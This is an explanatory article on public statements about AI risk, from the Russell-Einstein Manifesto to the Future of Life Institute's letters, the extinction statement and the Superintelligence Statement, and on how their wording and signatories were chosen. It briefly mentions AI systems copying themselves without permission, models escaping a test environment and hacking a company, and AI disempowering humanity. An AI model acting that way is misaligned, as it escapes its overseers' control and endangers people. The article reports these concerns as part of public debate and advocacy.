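# Public statements on AI risk by scientists, celebrities and other public figures

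## What a public risk statement is, and the main ones so far

A public risk statement is a short text that warns of a danger and carries the names of people who endorse it. Physicists used such statements to warn about nuclear war in the 1950s. Since 2015, and much more often since 2023, campaigners have used them to warn about artificial intelligence, collecting names from AI researchers, company executives, Nobel laureates, clergy, actors, former heads of state and, most recently, YouTube creators. People usually call a statement an open letter if it is addressed to somebody in particular, such as all AI companies or the US government. The people who endorse a statement are its signatories, and the group that writes it, recruits the names and publishes it is the organiser.

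Nearly every statement has four parts: a claim about the danger, a demand, a list of names and a launch. The extinction statement of May 2023 has all four. In one sentence, it claims that AI might wipe out humanity and demands that the world give this risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people had already signed when the organiser released the text and the names together on 30 May.

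Organisers put a good deal of work into the launch. They recruit the launch signatories privately, choose a date and venue, and often give reporters something else to write about. When the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, its press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, paired the list of signatories with an opinion poll. Everyone else signs later, through a web form, if the organiser offers one.

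### Surveys, petitions, pledges and speeches

A survey of experts puts questions to a defined group, or a sample of it, and reports all the answers, including those that dismiss the danger. A public statement lists only the people who agreed to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many others refused or were never asked. Signatures are public, though, whereas survey answers are normally anonymous. In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers name "common knowledge" as one of their aims, meaning that experts who are worried should be able to see that others are too.

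In a mass petition, the number of signatures matters far more than who signed. The World Peace Council's Stockholm Appeal of 1950, against nuclear weapons, supposedly gathered more than 273 million signatures, including those of every adult in the Soviet Union. Ekō, an online campaign group, is seeking a million signatures for *The Human Statement*, a demand that people stay in charge of AI. It had 340,000 in September 2026. Mass petitions and risk statements overlap, because several organisers of risk statements open their lists to the public after the launch and then advertise the total.

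The signatories of a risk statement mostly ask others to act, while companies that sign a pledge make promises about their own conduct. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a French initiative and promised shutdown mechanisms for their systems, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). A warning from a single leader has no list of signatories and relies only on the authority of the leader's office. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, issued such a warning the same month, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

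Two American non-profits organized most of the AI statements. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, does research and advocacy on what it calls societal-scale risks from AI.

A few terms recur in these statements. Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of every human. Superintelligence is AI far better than any human at practically every cognitive task. Nobody has built it, but several companies have said they intend to. A pause halts some kind of AI development for a limited time, whereas a prohibition stays in force until somebody lifts it.

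### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

The model for these statements is older than AI research. On 23 December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", about what a war with hydrogen bombs would do. According to *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account from McMaster University, which holds his papers, Russell at first wanted neutral states to set up an impartial commission of inquiry. He soon settled on a declaration by a small number of eminent scientists from different countries, which needed no government. He wanted both communists and anti-communists to sign, and drafted the text so that both could accept it. Albert Einstein agreed that the signatories should be politically balanced and signed on his deathbed.

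Eleven people signed, nine of whom were already Nobel laureates. They included Max Born, Linus Pauling, Hideki Yukawa, Joseph Rotblat and the French communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who had initiated the Stockholm Appeal. Some of the scientists Russell approached declined. Two signatories attached reservations, which appear as footnotes. Joliot-Curie wanted to narrow the phrase about renouncing war to war between states, and the geneticist Hermann Muller wanted any disarmament to be balanced.

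In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, Russell and Einstein (1955) reported that experts thought a nuclear war could end the human race, that nobody could be sure it would not, and that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". They did not predict that it would, so their claim is more careful than its reputation suggests. They urged governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. They would welcome a treaty against nuclear weapons "only as a first step", because both sides would start building bombs again in wartime.

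Russell presented the Manifesto to reporters in London on 9 July 1955. Pugwash, the organisation that later grew out of it, describes a room of curious journalists who had come for a mysterious announcement. The news that signing it had been Einstein's last public act made the story more dramatic. Not all the coverage was friendly, and some critics thought it naive to expect such an appeal to resolve the Cold War.

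Governments did not renounce war as the Manifesto urged, but the signatories could act on its opening call for scientists to meet. Arranging the meeting took two years because of difficulties with money, organisation and finding a politically balanced group. In 1957 twenty-two scientists, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one participant from China, met at an industrialist's retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. They set up a committee to keep the meetings going. McMaster University credits the Pugwash conferences with a crucial role in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Norwegian Nobel Committee (1995), which gave that year's Peace Prize jointly to Rotblat and to Pugwash, wrote that the Manifesto had "laid the foundations" for the conferences.

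That is a respectable record, though most of the credit belongs to the Pugwash conferences, which began only in 1957. The treaty came eight years after the press conference, and plenty of other people were working towards a test ban. The Manifesto's clearest result was the Pugwash organisation.

### The two letters of 2015

Sixty years later the Future of Life Institute published the same kind of statement about AI, in a much milder tone. Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed its first open letter by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), barely warns of anything. The signatories write of "huge" potential benefits and of "potential pitfalls", and recommend more research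 on making AI systems do what their makers want. A longer attached document gives examples of such research, from law and economics to computer security.

AI researchers had nothing to lose by signing the statement, since it asked for more work in their own field. That probably explains why the list was so broad. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed, as did all three founders of DeepMind and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. So did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers who had argued for years that superintelligence could destroy humanity. LeCun later became one of the best-known critics of that argument. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, all famous figures from outside the field, also signed.

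The second letter made a more specific demand, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015. The signatories meant weapons that pick and attack targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who match a description. They did not include cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argues that these weapons would be cheap because, unlike nuclear weapons, they need no rare materials. The signatories therefore expected that once one major power started building them, everyone would, and that they would end up on the black market as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They also worried that the weapons could harm their field by turning the public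 against AI as a whole.

This letter is an early example of how a headline total can mislead, because most signatories were not researchers in the field. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by the launch. The Future of Life Institute (2015) later counted 20,171 signatures, of which 2,981, or about 15 per cent, came from researchers in the field.

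### The statements since 2023

Public statements on AI risk became prominent in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the Pause letter, came out in March, and the extinction statement followed ten weeks later, in May. A larger wave of statements began in September 2025.

The Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. According to its press release, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA, no relation to the American Center for AI Safety), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley ran it. More than 200 people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates, former presidents of Colombia and Ireland, the actor and writer Stephen Fry, and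 a few company employees, among them Anthropic's head of information security.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. A red line is an outright prohibition. It can apply to something people do with AI, such as mass surveillance, or to something an AI system must never do whatever its user asks, such as copying itself without permission. The organisers gave examples of both kinds but left the choice of red lines to governments.

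This statement's demand is about to go unmet, and few other AI statements make demands that can fail so clearly. Within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any central international control of AI. In late November 2026, with five weeks of the year left, Guterres was still asking nations to set up safeguards within the next twelve months. By then, two of the three organisers had moved to a narrower aim, joining AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) on 24 September. It urges limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

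Four more statements followed the Global Call. The Superintelligence Statement came a month later. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, lists 33 principles on subjects from off-switches to child protection. In July, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Pacing letter. In the autumn, a group of online video creators were the public face of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*.

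The totals below are hard to compare because organisers admit signatories on very different terms. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each launch signature on the extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Only organisations and "prominent individuals" can endorse the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and only company employees could sign the Pacing letter. Anyone can sign the Pause letter and the Superintelligence Statement online. A list of 1,171 names may therefore be harder to gather than one of 30,000.

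Signatures on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* are the hardest to count. The institute counted more than 15,000 on the first day, 22 October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 50,000 soon afterwards. In July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel Ekō petition. By August the institute's index of open letters listed 134,015. It is unclear where the additional signatures came from, or whether the two figures measure the same thing.

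| Launch | Statement | Organiser | Demand | Kind of signatory | Signatures (date of count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research priorities letter | Future of Life Institute | More research on robust and beneficial AI | AI researchers; a few famous scientists and entrepreneurs | 11,251 (September 2026) |
| July 2015 | Autonomous weapons letter | Future of Life Institute | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | AI and robotics researchers; a larger number of other people | 34,378 (May 2026) |
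| March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | Halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Researchers and technology figures; open to the public | 31,810 (August 2026) |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | Global priority for reducing extinction risk from AI | AI professors, heads of AI companies, other public figures | Hundreds (May 2023) |
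| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | CeSIA, The Future Society, Center for Human-Compatible AI | International agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | Nobel laureates, former heads of state, scientists | More than 200 people (September 2025) |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence Statement | Future of Life Institute | Prohibition on superintelligence until science and the public agree | Scientists, religious leaders, politicians, entertainers; open to the public | 71,390 (July 2026) or 134,015 (August 2026) |
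| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | A coalition; the Future of Life Institute lists it among its letters | 33 principles, including a prohibition on superintelligence | Prominent individuals and organisations | 908 people, 313 organisations (December 2026) |
| July 2026 | Pacing letter | Employees of AI companies | US support for international tools to pace automated AI development | Company staff, from engineers to chief executives | 1,171 (29 July 2026); more than 1,300 (October 2026) |
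| Autumn 2026 | Team Human statement | Creators, with the Center for AI Safety | Global slowdown through international agreements | Online creators; open to the public | Creators with over 300 million subscribers between them (October 2026) |

### How demands and signatories changed

The demands grew, though not steadily. Signatories wanted research in January 2015, a six-month pause by 2023, a prohibition with no end date by 2025, and a worldwide slowdown by late 2026. The weapons letter had already asked for a ban in 2015, but on one use of AI rather than on more capable systems in general. The extinction statement set no policy because, as the Center for AI Safety later explained, it was meant to establish a consensus about the risk. The Pacing letter is also milder than the texts before and after it, since its signatories asked the US government to help develop the tools that would make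 slowing down possible, rather than asking anyone to slow down.

The kinds of people who signed changed as well. Specialists dominated the first list, with Hawking and Musk as the exceptions. The launch signatories in October 2025 included the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. The Pacing letter then added AI companies' own employees. Heads of AI companies had signed a statement in 2023, but never alongside more than a thousand employees. Fortune (2026) named Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) contrasted them with the academics, sceptics and local opponents of data centres who had led the campaign until then. OpenAI's chief executive,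 Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped to shape the wording, so the employees were hardly acting against management.

Team Human's creators have no special knowledge of AI and mostly do not claim any, but they have large audiences. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, has 83 million subscribers, and the animation channel Kurzgesagt has 25 million. Their viewers can sign too, and the form asks for a postal code so that the campaign can send each signature to the signer's legislator.

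## How the wording is chosen

Whoever drafts a public risk statement has to trade precision against breadth of support. A precise demand specifies what governments and companies should do, but each detail gives somebody a reason not to sign. More people will sign a vague text, but it commits them to less.

Adding clauses to a statement can sharply reduce the number of signatures, even if no clause is especially controversial. Suppose, as an invented example, that an organiser invites 1,000 people, who each accept any one clause with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and sign only if they accept the whole text. A statement with *n* clauses then gets about 1,000 × 0.8ⁿ signatures, which is 800 for one clause, 328 for five and 107 for ten.

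Real drafters probably do better than this, partly because opinions cluster. If 800 of the people accept each clause with probability 0.95 and the other 200 with probability 0.2, the average is still 0.8, but a ten-clause text keeps about 479 signatures. People also tolerate some clauses they dislike. If everyone in the original example would overlook up to two of the ten clauses, about 678 would sign. Interviews with signatories of the Pause letter found that some had signed despite largely disagreeing with the text. The model also leaves out clauses that gain signatures by reassuring people who would otherwise have refused.

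### The Pause letter

The Pause letter runs to more than 500 words. Its signatories ask all AI labs for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. They want the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. If the labs can't arrange this quickly, the signatories want governments to impose a moratorium.

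The rest of the Future of Life Institute's text opens with several reasons for the pause, including propaganda, job losses and "nonhuman minds" that might replace us, so a reader who shares only one of these worries still has a reason to sign. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also want seven kinds of government policy, including new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks and liability for harm. One sentence reassures readers that the signatories do not want to pause AI development in general.

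Critics objected to the letter's specific terms. Sam Altman thought it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He had a point, because the drafters never said how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". In a comment reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Nate Soares* page, the blogger Scott Alexander noted that many people made fun of the six-month term, since nobody had explained what the delay would achieve. OpenAI, the company most likely to train a larger model in that time, had already announced that it wasn't planning to. Alexander saw the letter as a compromise between people who disliked the pace of AI for different reasons.

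Precise demands also go out of date. According to Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*, the labs ignored the pause, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. The institute's web form still accepts signatures, so anyone who signs now is asking companies to stop at a level they passed long ago. The clause about governments has lasted better. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted it in a draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, although the signatories had wanted a moratorium on training and never mentioned construction.

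### The extinction statement

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety went to the other extreme with a 22-word statement that proposes no policy: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular dangers or remedies. He had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He told Meyer's newsletter much the same, adding that with longer texts "people might object to small details". He hoped that policy ideas would come afterwards.

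Altman, who had criticised the Pause letter, signed this one. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted company leaders because they could advertise the power of their technology without accepting any limit on it. Nothing in the sentence would oblige a company to change its plans, though Altman did support regulation. He had asked the Senate for it that same month, and Roose reported that he also supported government licences for the makers of the largest models.

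In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks used nuclear war as an example of a danger that countries had worked together to reduce, and asked for "the same level of effort" on AI. He used pandemics as an example of a danger that the public had ignored until it arrived, and wanted institutions in place earlier for AI.

The word "alongside" was ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean that AI deserves as much attention as pandemics or that it is as dangerous as they are. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed but was surprised by the headlines about extinction. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". He had signed because he put AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons "in the same bucket" of serious risks and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very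 low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

A professor of AI had the opposite complaint, in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*. He was willing to work on reducing any such risk, but thought that such a sentence was bound to cause alarm and that its writers should explain what they were afraid of. An explanation would have helped the public, but it would also have reopened the disagreements Hendrycks was trying to avoid, since experts who expect an engineered plague and those who expect a rogue machine could both sign the sentence as it stood.

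### The Superintelligence Statement

The Superintelligence Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work "will be done safely and controllably". At 30 words, it is more prescriptive than the extinction statement and much less detailed than the Pause letter, as the blogger TheZvi observed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. It proposes a policy without specifying a threshold, a date or who would enforce it.

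It is unclear who would judge the scientific consensus. Governments could ask national academies, commission an international report or survey researchers, and these methods might give different answers. Governments would also have to decide which scientists count, which is awkward because many of the leading specialists work for the companies that want to build the technology. "Broad" allows for some dissenters, but the drafters did not say how many.

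Consensus may also be the wrong test. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the Statement but criticized this condition in a comment accompanying his signature. He wrote that a consensus of alchemists in the year 1100 would not have guaranteed a potion of immortality. His comment appears in *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post on the LessWrong forum by a supporter who had circulated the Statement privately for months. Soares's objection is a good one, because scientists can agree and be wrong, especially in a young field, and with superintelligence they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

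The second condition, public buy-in, is no easier to apply. The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement with a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. The poll is decent evidence that the American public has not bought in, but it doesn't establish what would count as buy-in. The term could mean a bare majority or two-thirds, measured by a poll or a referendum, in one country or all of them.

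The organisers' use of the poll shows how much its meaning depends on who interprets it. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently subtracted the 5 per cent from 100, but some of the remaining people may have had no opinion, and a person can reject unregulated development and still want the country to build superintelligence first, under regulation. Soares disliked this condition too, and wrote that the public should not have a veto over progress, though he thought people were right to object to the current race.

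One of TheZvi's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met both conditions. Very few technologies probably met them before being built. Supporters would answer that few technologies could kill everybody, and that the conditions are strict on purpose.

### Recognising superintelligence in advance

A regulator would first need a definition, and the organisers published two. The Future of Life Institute's introduction to the Statement describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at mathematics, programming and chemistry but was bad at persuading people might meet the second definition but not the first.

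Other people have set the threshold for superintelligence lower still. Gizmodo described superintelligence as another name for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill could therefore ban a system about as good as a person that the Statement would allow.

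All these definitions describe a finished system, but the signatories want to prohibit development, when there is no finished system to test. A regulator would have to act on indirect signs, such as the computing power a company plans to use, test results from partly trained models, or the company's declared aims. Each of these can mislead. For instance, a limit on computing power would not cover a system trained with a better method that needs less computing power.

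TheZvi proposed the more general rule that nobody should be allowed to take a step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He argued that people who think superintelligence is far away have little to fear from this rule, because on their view it would hardly affect AI development for years. That is a fair reply to those critics, but the rule's effect would depend on how likely officials think a step is to bring about superintelligence. An official who expects superintelligence in 2050 would approve almost everything, while one who expects it next year might stop the next large training run.

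Sanders and Casar would give the job to a new federal agency, which would monitor advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any artificial superintelligence. The agency would need that last power only if somebody had built a superintelligence despite the ban, so the sponsors seem to accept that it might not notice in time to stop them.

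### A ban or a safety requirement

Signatories and reporters disagreed about what kind of demand the Statement makes. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in a press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction. In the same release, Tegmark said that "experts want to ban it".

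Like Tegmark, most headline writers treated the statement as a call for a ban. Bloomberg's headline was *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A signatory writing in Asia Times described an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. But Digital Watch's headline was *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, and its article used the word "slowdown". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* used "moratorium".

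"Ban" is the most accurate of these words, because the Statement calls for a prohibition with no end date. Stuart Russell's reading fits the first condition, on safety, since regulators keep new medicines off the market until the makers show that they are safe, and nobody calls that a ban on medicine. But it doesn't fit the second, on public support, because drug regulators don't ask whether the public wants a drug. The Statement would keep even a demonstrably safe superintelligence illegal until people agreed to it.

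The phrase "not lifted before" is also easy to misread. It means that both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, but it doesn't oblige anyone to lift it once they are. Another signatory, whom the LessWrong post names only as Tsvi, hesitated because the text seemed to him to permit superhuman AI after some scientific consensus and public support, when he thought it would still be too dangerous in many cases. He eventually decided, correctly, that he "technically" agreed with the wording.

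### The Team Human statement

The Team Human statement is shorter and vaguer than the Superintelligence Statement. It begins with the claim that "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it". The signatories then call, "alongside a chorus of experts", for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The reference to experts suits a campaign led by video creators, who can cite expert knowledge without claiming to have it.

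The signatories' only specific demand is that governments slow AI down together, by agreement, so the text does not support a country or company stopping alone. The signatories do not say which AI should slow down, by how much or for how long, or which countries have to take part.

The campaign addresses some of these questions on its website. Team Human proposes to track and guard the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and to create an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It wants the United States, China and other major nations to agree on enforced safety standards. It also joins the call to build no smarter-than-human AI until scientists and the public agree. None of this is in the two sentences above the signature form. If the Center for AI Safety delivers a million signatures to lawmakers, it can fairly say that a million people want a slowdown,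 but not that they support tracking chips.

Loose wording makes it easier to recruit signatories with different concerns. One creator signed because AI models had escaped a test environment and hacked a company, another wanted to fight misinformation, and a third named the environment as her first concern. Two of the three might not have signed a text about chips and inspectors.

### The objection that the demands are vague

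The policy analyst Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks vague wording hides the unpleasant part of a policy. He called the Superintelligence Statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any detailed version of the policy would "not feel nice to sign". He argued that the world would need a global organisation with practically unchecked power to stop everyone from building superintelligence, and that people should think about what that organisation might do. Sriram Krishnan, who was then advising the White House on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

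TheZvi collected the replies. Scott Alexander defended statements of intent without a plan, because they let people see that others care, and plans can follow. He also doubted that enforcement would have to take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark compared the Statement to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters could demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is much easier to restrict. He and Tegmark also disagreed about what intelligence and superintelligence are, and continued the argument the following month in a public debate hosted by Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs Dean Ball*.

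Tegmark's analogy supports making the demand early, but it is less useful for carrying out the demand. Factory inspectors could see children at work, and a law could settle doubtful cases by setting a minimum age. An inspector of AI companies would be looking for something that does not exist yet and that people define in several ways.

Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to waiting until it was "proven safe", because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised. He imagined that the drafters had added the condition as a concession to people like Ball. TheZvi doubted that Ball would really have stayed silent, which seems a reasonable doubt. Still, the exchange suggests that a softening clause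 can annoy the people it was supposed to win over.

Ball is right that the details can change what a person has agreed to, as the Sanders and Casar bill shows. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes a permanent ban, with neither of the Statement's conditions for lifting it, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. A person could sign the Superintelligence Statement in good faith and oppose all of that. The Statement still gives governments some evidence of whether eminent people reject a race to superintelligence, but a politician who cites the signatories in support of a particular law is guessing that they agree with it.

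### Refusing, and signing anyway

Company leaders were willing to sign a statement about priorities, but not one calling for a prohibition. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement in 2023. Tegmark wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* that two years later he personally invited the heads of all the leading US AI companies to sign the Superintelligence Statement, and none did. He welcomed this because it separated people who oppose the AI race from people who want to win it safely.

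Others rejected that division. In the replies to Tegmark's post, one commenter wanted people to try for global coordination but also invest in safety in case that failed, and did not think a relatively responsible developer should stop on its own. Another, who appears to work at OpenAI, would not sign "because I disagree with it". They still encouraged any OpenAI employee who wanted to sign to do so, and expected that signing would not harm anyone professionally.

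Some people agree with a statement and still refuse to sign it. In *Making legible that many experts think we are not on track*, Ishual and colleagues listed the reasons they heard while circulating a different one-sentence call to ban superintelligence, mostly among safety researchers outside the big companies. Some people objected to an ambiguous term or would have phrased the point differently, and some wanted their own main concern included. Others did not want a permanent ban, or wanted to know how it would end. Several reasons were unrelated to the wording, such as disliking public attention or not feeling expert enough.

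The organisers replied that a person's favourite wording is probably unique to that person, and that anyone can publish a fuller view elsewhere. They conceded that people have a good reason to refuse to sign if the sentence does not accurately capture their views. They added that any change to the text means asking everyone who has already signed to confirm that they still agree. A commenter suggested first asking the most important researchers what they would be willing to sign, then drafting the text to fit. This produces fewer refusals but gives those researchers a great deal of influence over the text.

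The Future of Life Institute's two conditions answer two of the objections on Ishual's list, because they specify how the prohibition could end and show that it need not be permanent. But they also put off Ball and nearly put off Tsvi. The invented model at the start of this section does not allow for a clause that both answers objections and puts people off.

Wording clearly affected which statements TheZvi signed. He refused to sign the Pause letter, which he considered deeply flawed, but signed both the extinction statement and the Superintelligence Statement. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* describes that statement as another call for a pause, yet the couple who wrote the piece signed it in 2025 after staying away from earlier appeals for one.

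Soares was willing to sign almost any statement whose general aim he supported. He had signed the Pause letter, and he signed the Superintelligence Statement even though he rejected an outright public veto and thought scientific consensus an insufficient test. By TheZvi's account, Soares would have written a different statement but wanted to avoid "the narcissism of small differences", Freud's phrase for quarrels between people who nearly agree. This attitude is sensible for Soares, who thinks the race is suicidal, because the exact conditions for ending a prohibition matter little by comparison. The same reasoning does not apply to Schneier, who disagreed with the main claim.

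Signatories of the Superintelligence Statement can attach a comment of up to 600 characters to their names, much as Joliot-Curie and Muller attached footnotes to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Soares and Tsvi used theirs to record doubts. The comments let people sign without misrepresenting their views to anyone who looks them up, but the total on the front page does not distinguish reluctant signatures from enthusiastic ones.

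## Who organises the statements, who signs and why

Most signatories first see a public risk statement after its wording is final. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the Pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories first heard of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. They could sign the text as written or decline, which partly explains why so many people sign with reservations.

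### From draft to launch

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported that the institute personally collected signatures from hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures in the weeks before it published the Pause letter. The first few names help to attract the rest, since a researcher who would hesitate to sign alone may be willing to sign once Bengio has. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he disagreed with both the letter's request and its reasons. He signed anyway, partly because he saw who the main signatories were and expected them to give it "a potential for public impact".

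Recruiting supporters can take months. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, described a long series of conversations with Max Tegmark before her union endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration (Nguyen, 2026, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*).

The organiser must then check that each signatory is who they claim to be. Staff can contact a few hundred launch signatories directly, but they need a quicker method once the public can sign. After launching the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety asked people to confirm a work email address and published only the names it considered prominent enough. Some supporters complained that new names were slow to appear while the statement was in the news.

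Organisers usually give reporters the text and the main names under an embargo, an agreement to publish nothing before a set time, so the coverage appears all at once. Bloomberg's story on the Superintelligence Statement is time-stamped 4:01 a.m. UTC on 22 October 2025, one minute past midnight in New York, so the institute had almost certainly set an embargo. The time stamp also helps to date the launch, because the institute's own pages give the wrong dates. Its press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and its index of open letters lists the statement under 22 September 2025, but Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported the launch on 22 October.

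The institute released its poll the same day and opened the statement to the public. According to Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI*, more than 800 public figures had signed by the launch. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, soon reported more than 29,000 signatures. Around the end of October, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* put the total at "almost 65,000", despite its headline.

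About nine-tenths of the signatures on the statement's own site the following July had arrived in the first ten days or so, while the statement was in the news and sympathetic video creators were urging their viewers to sign. The institute's index of open letters lists a much higher total for August, which doesn't fit this pattern.

### False names on the Pause letter

The launch of the Pause letter went badly because somebody shared the link on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added names to a list that the institute was not ready to publish. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that the names of Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top. Altman's was especially surprising, since he would have been asking his own company to stop work.

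Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, told Gorrell that both signatures were fake and that the institute had removed them and tightened its checks. Altman's name nevertheless came back after the embargo ended, and both his name and the rapper Ja Rule's appeared near the top of the list. The names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, were also on the list for a time, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

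The false names made people doubt the real ones. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they were shocked by some of the names and didn't trust any of the list. Reporters had to check whether Elon Musk had signed (he had), and Tegmark had to confirm that Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari had signed. The institute stopped adding to the public list when it had more than 1,100 names, while its staff worked through the backlog.

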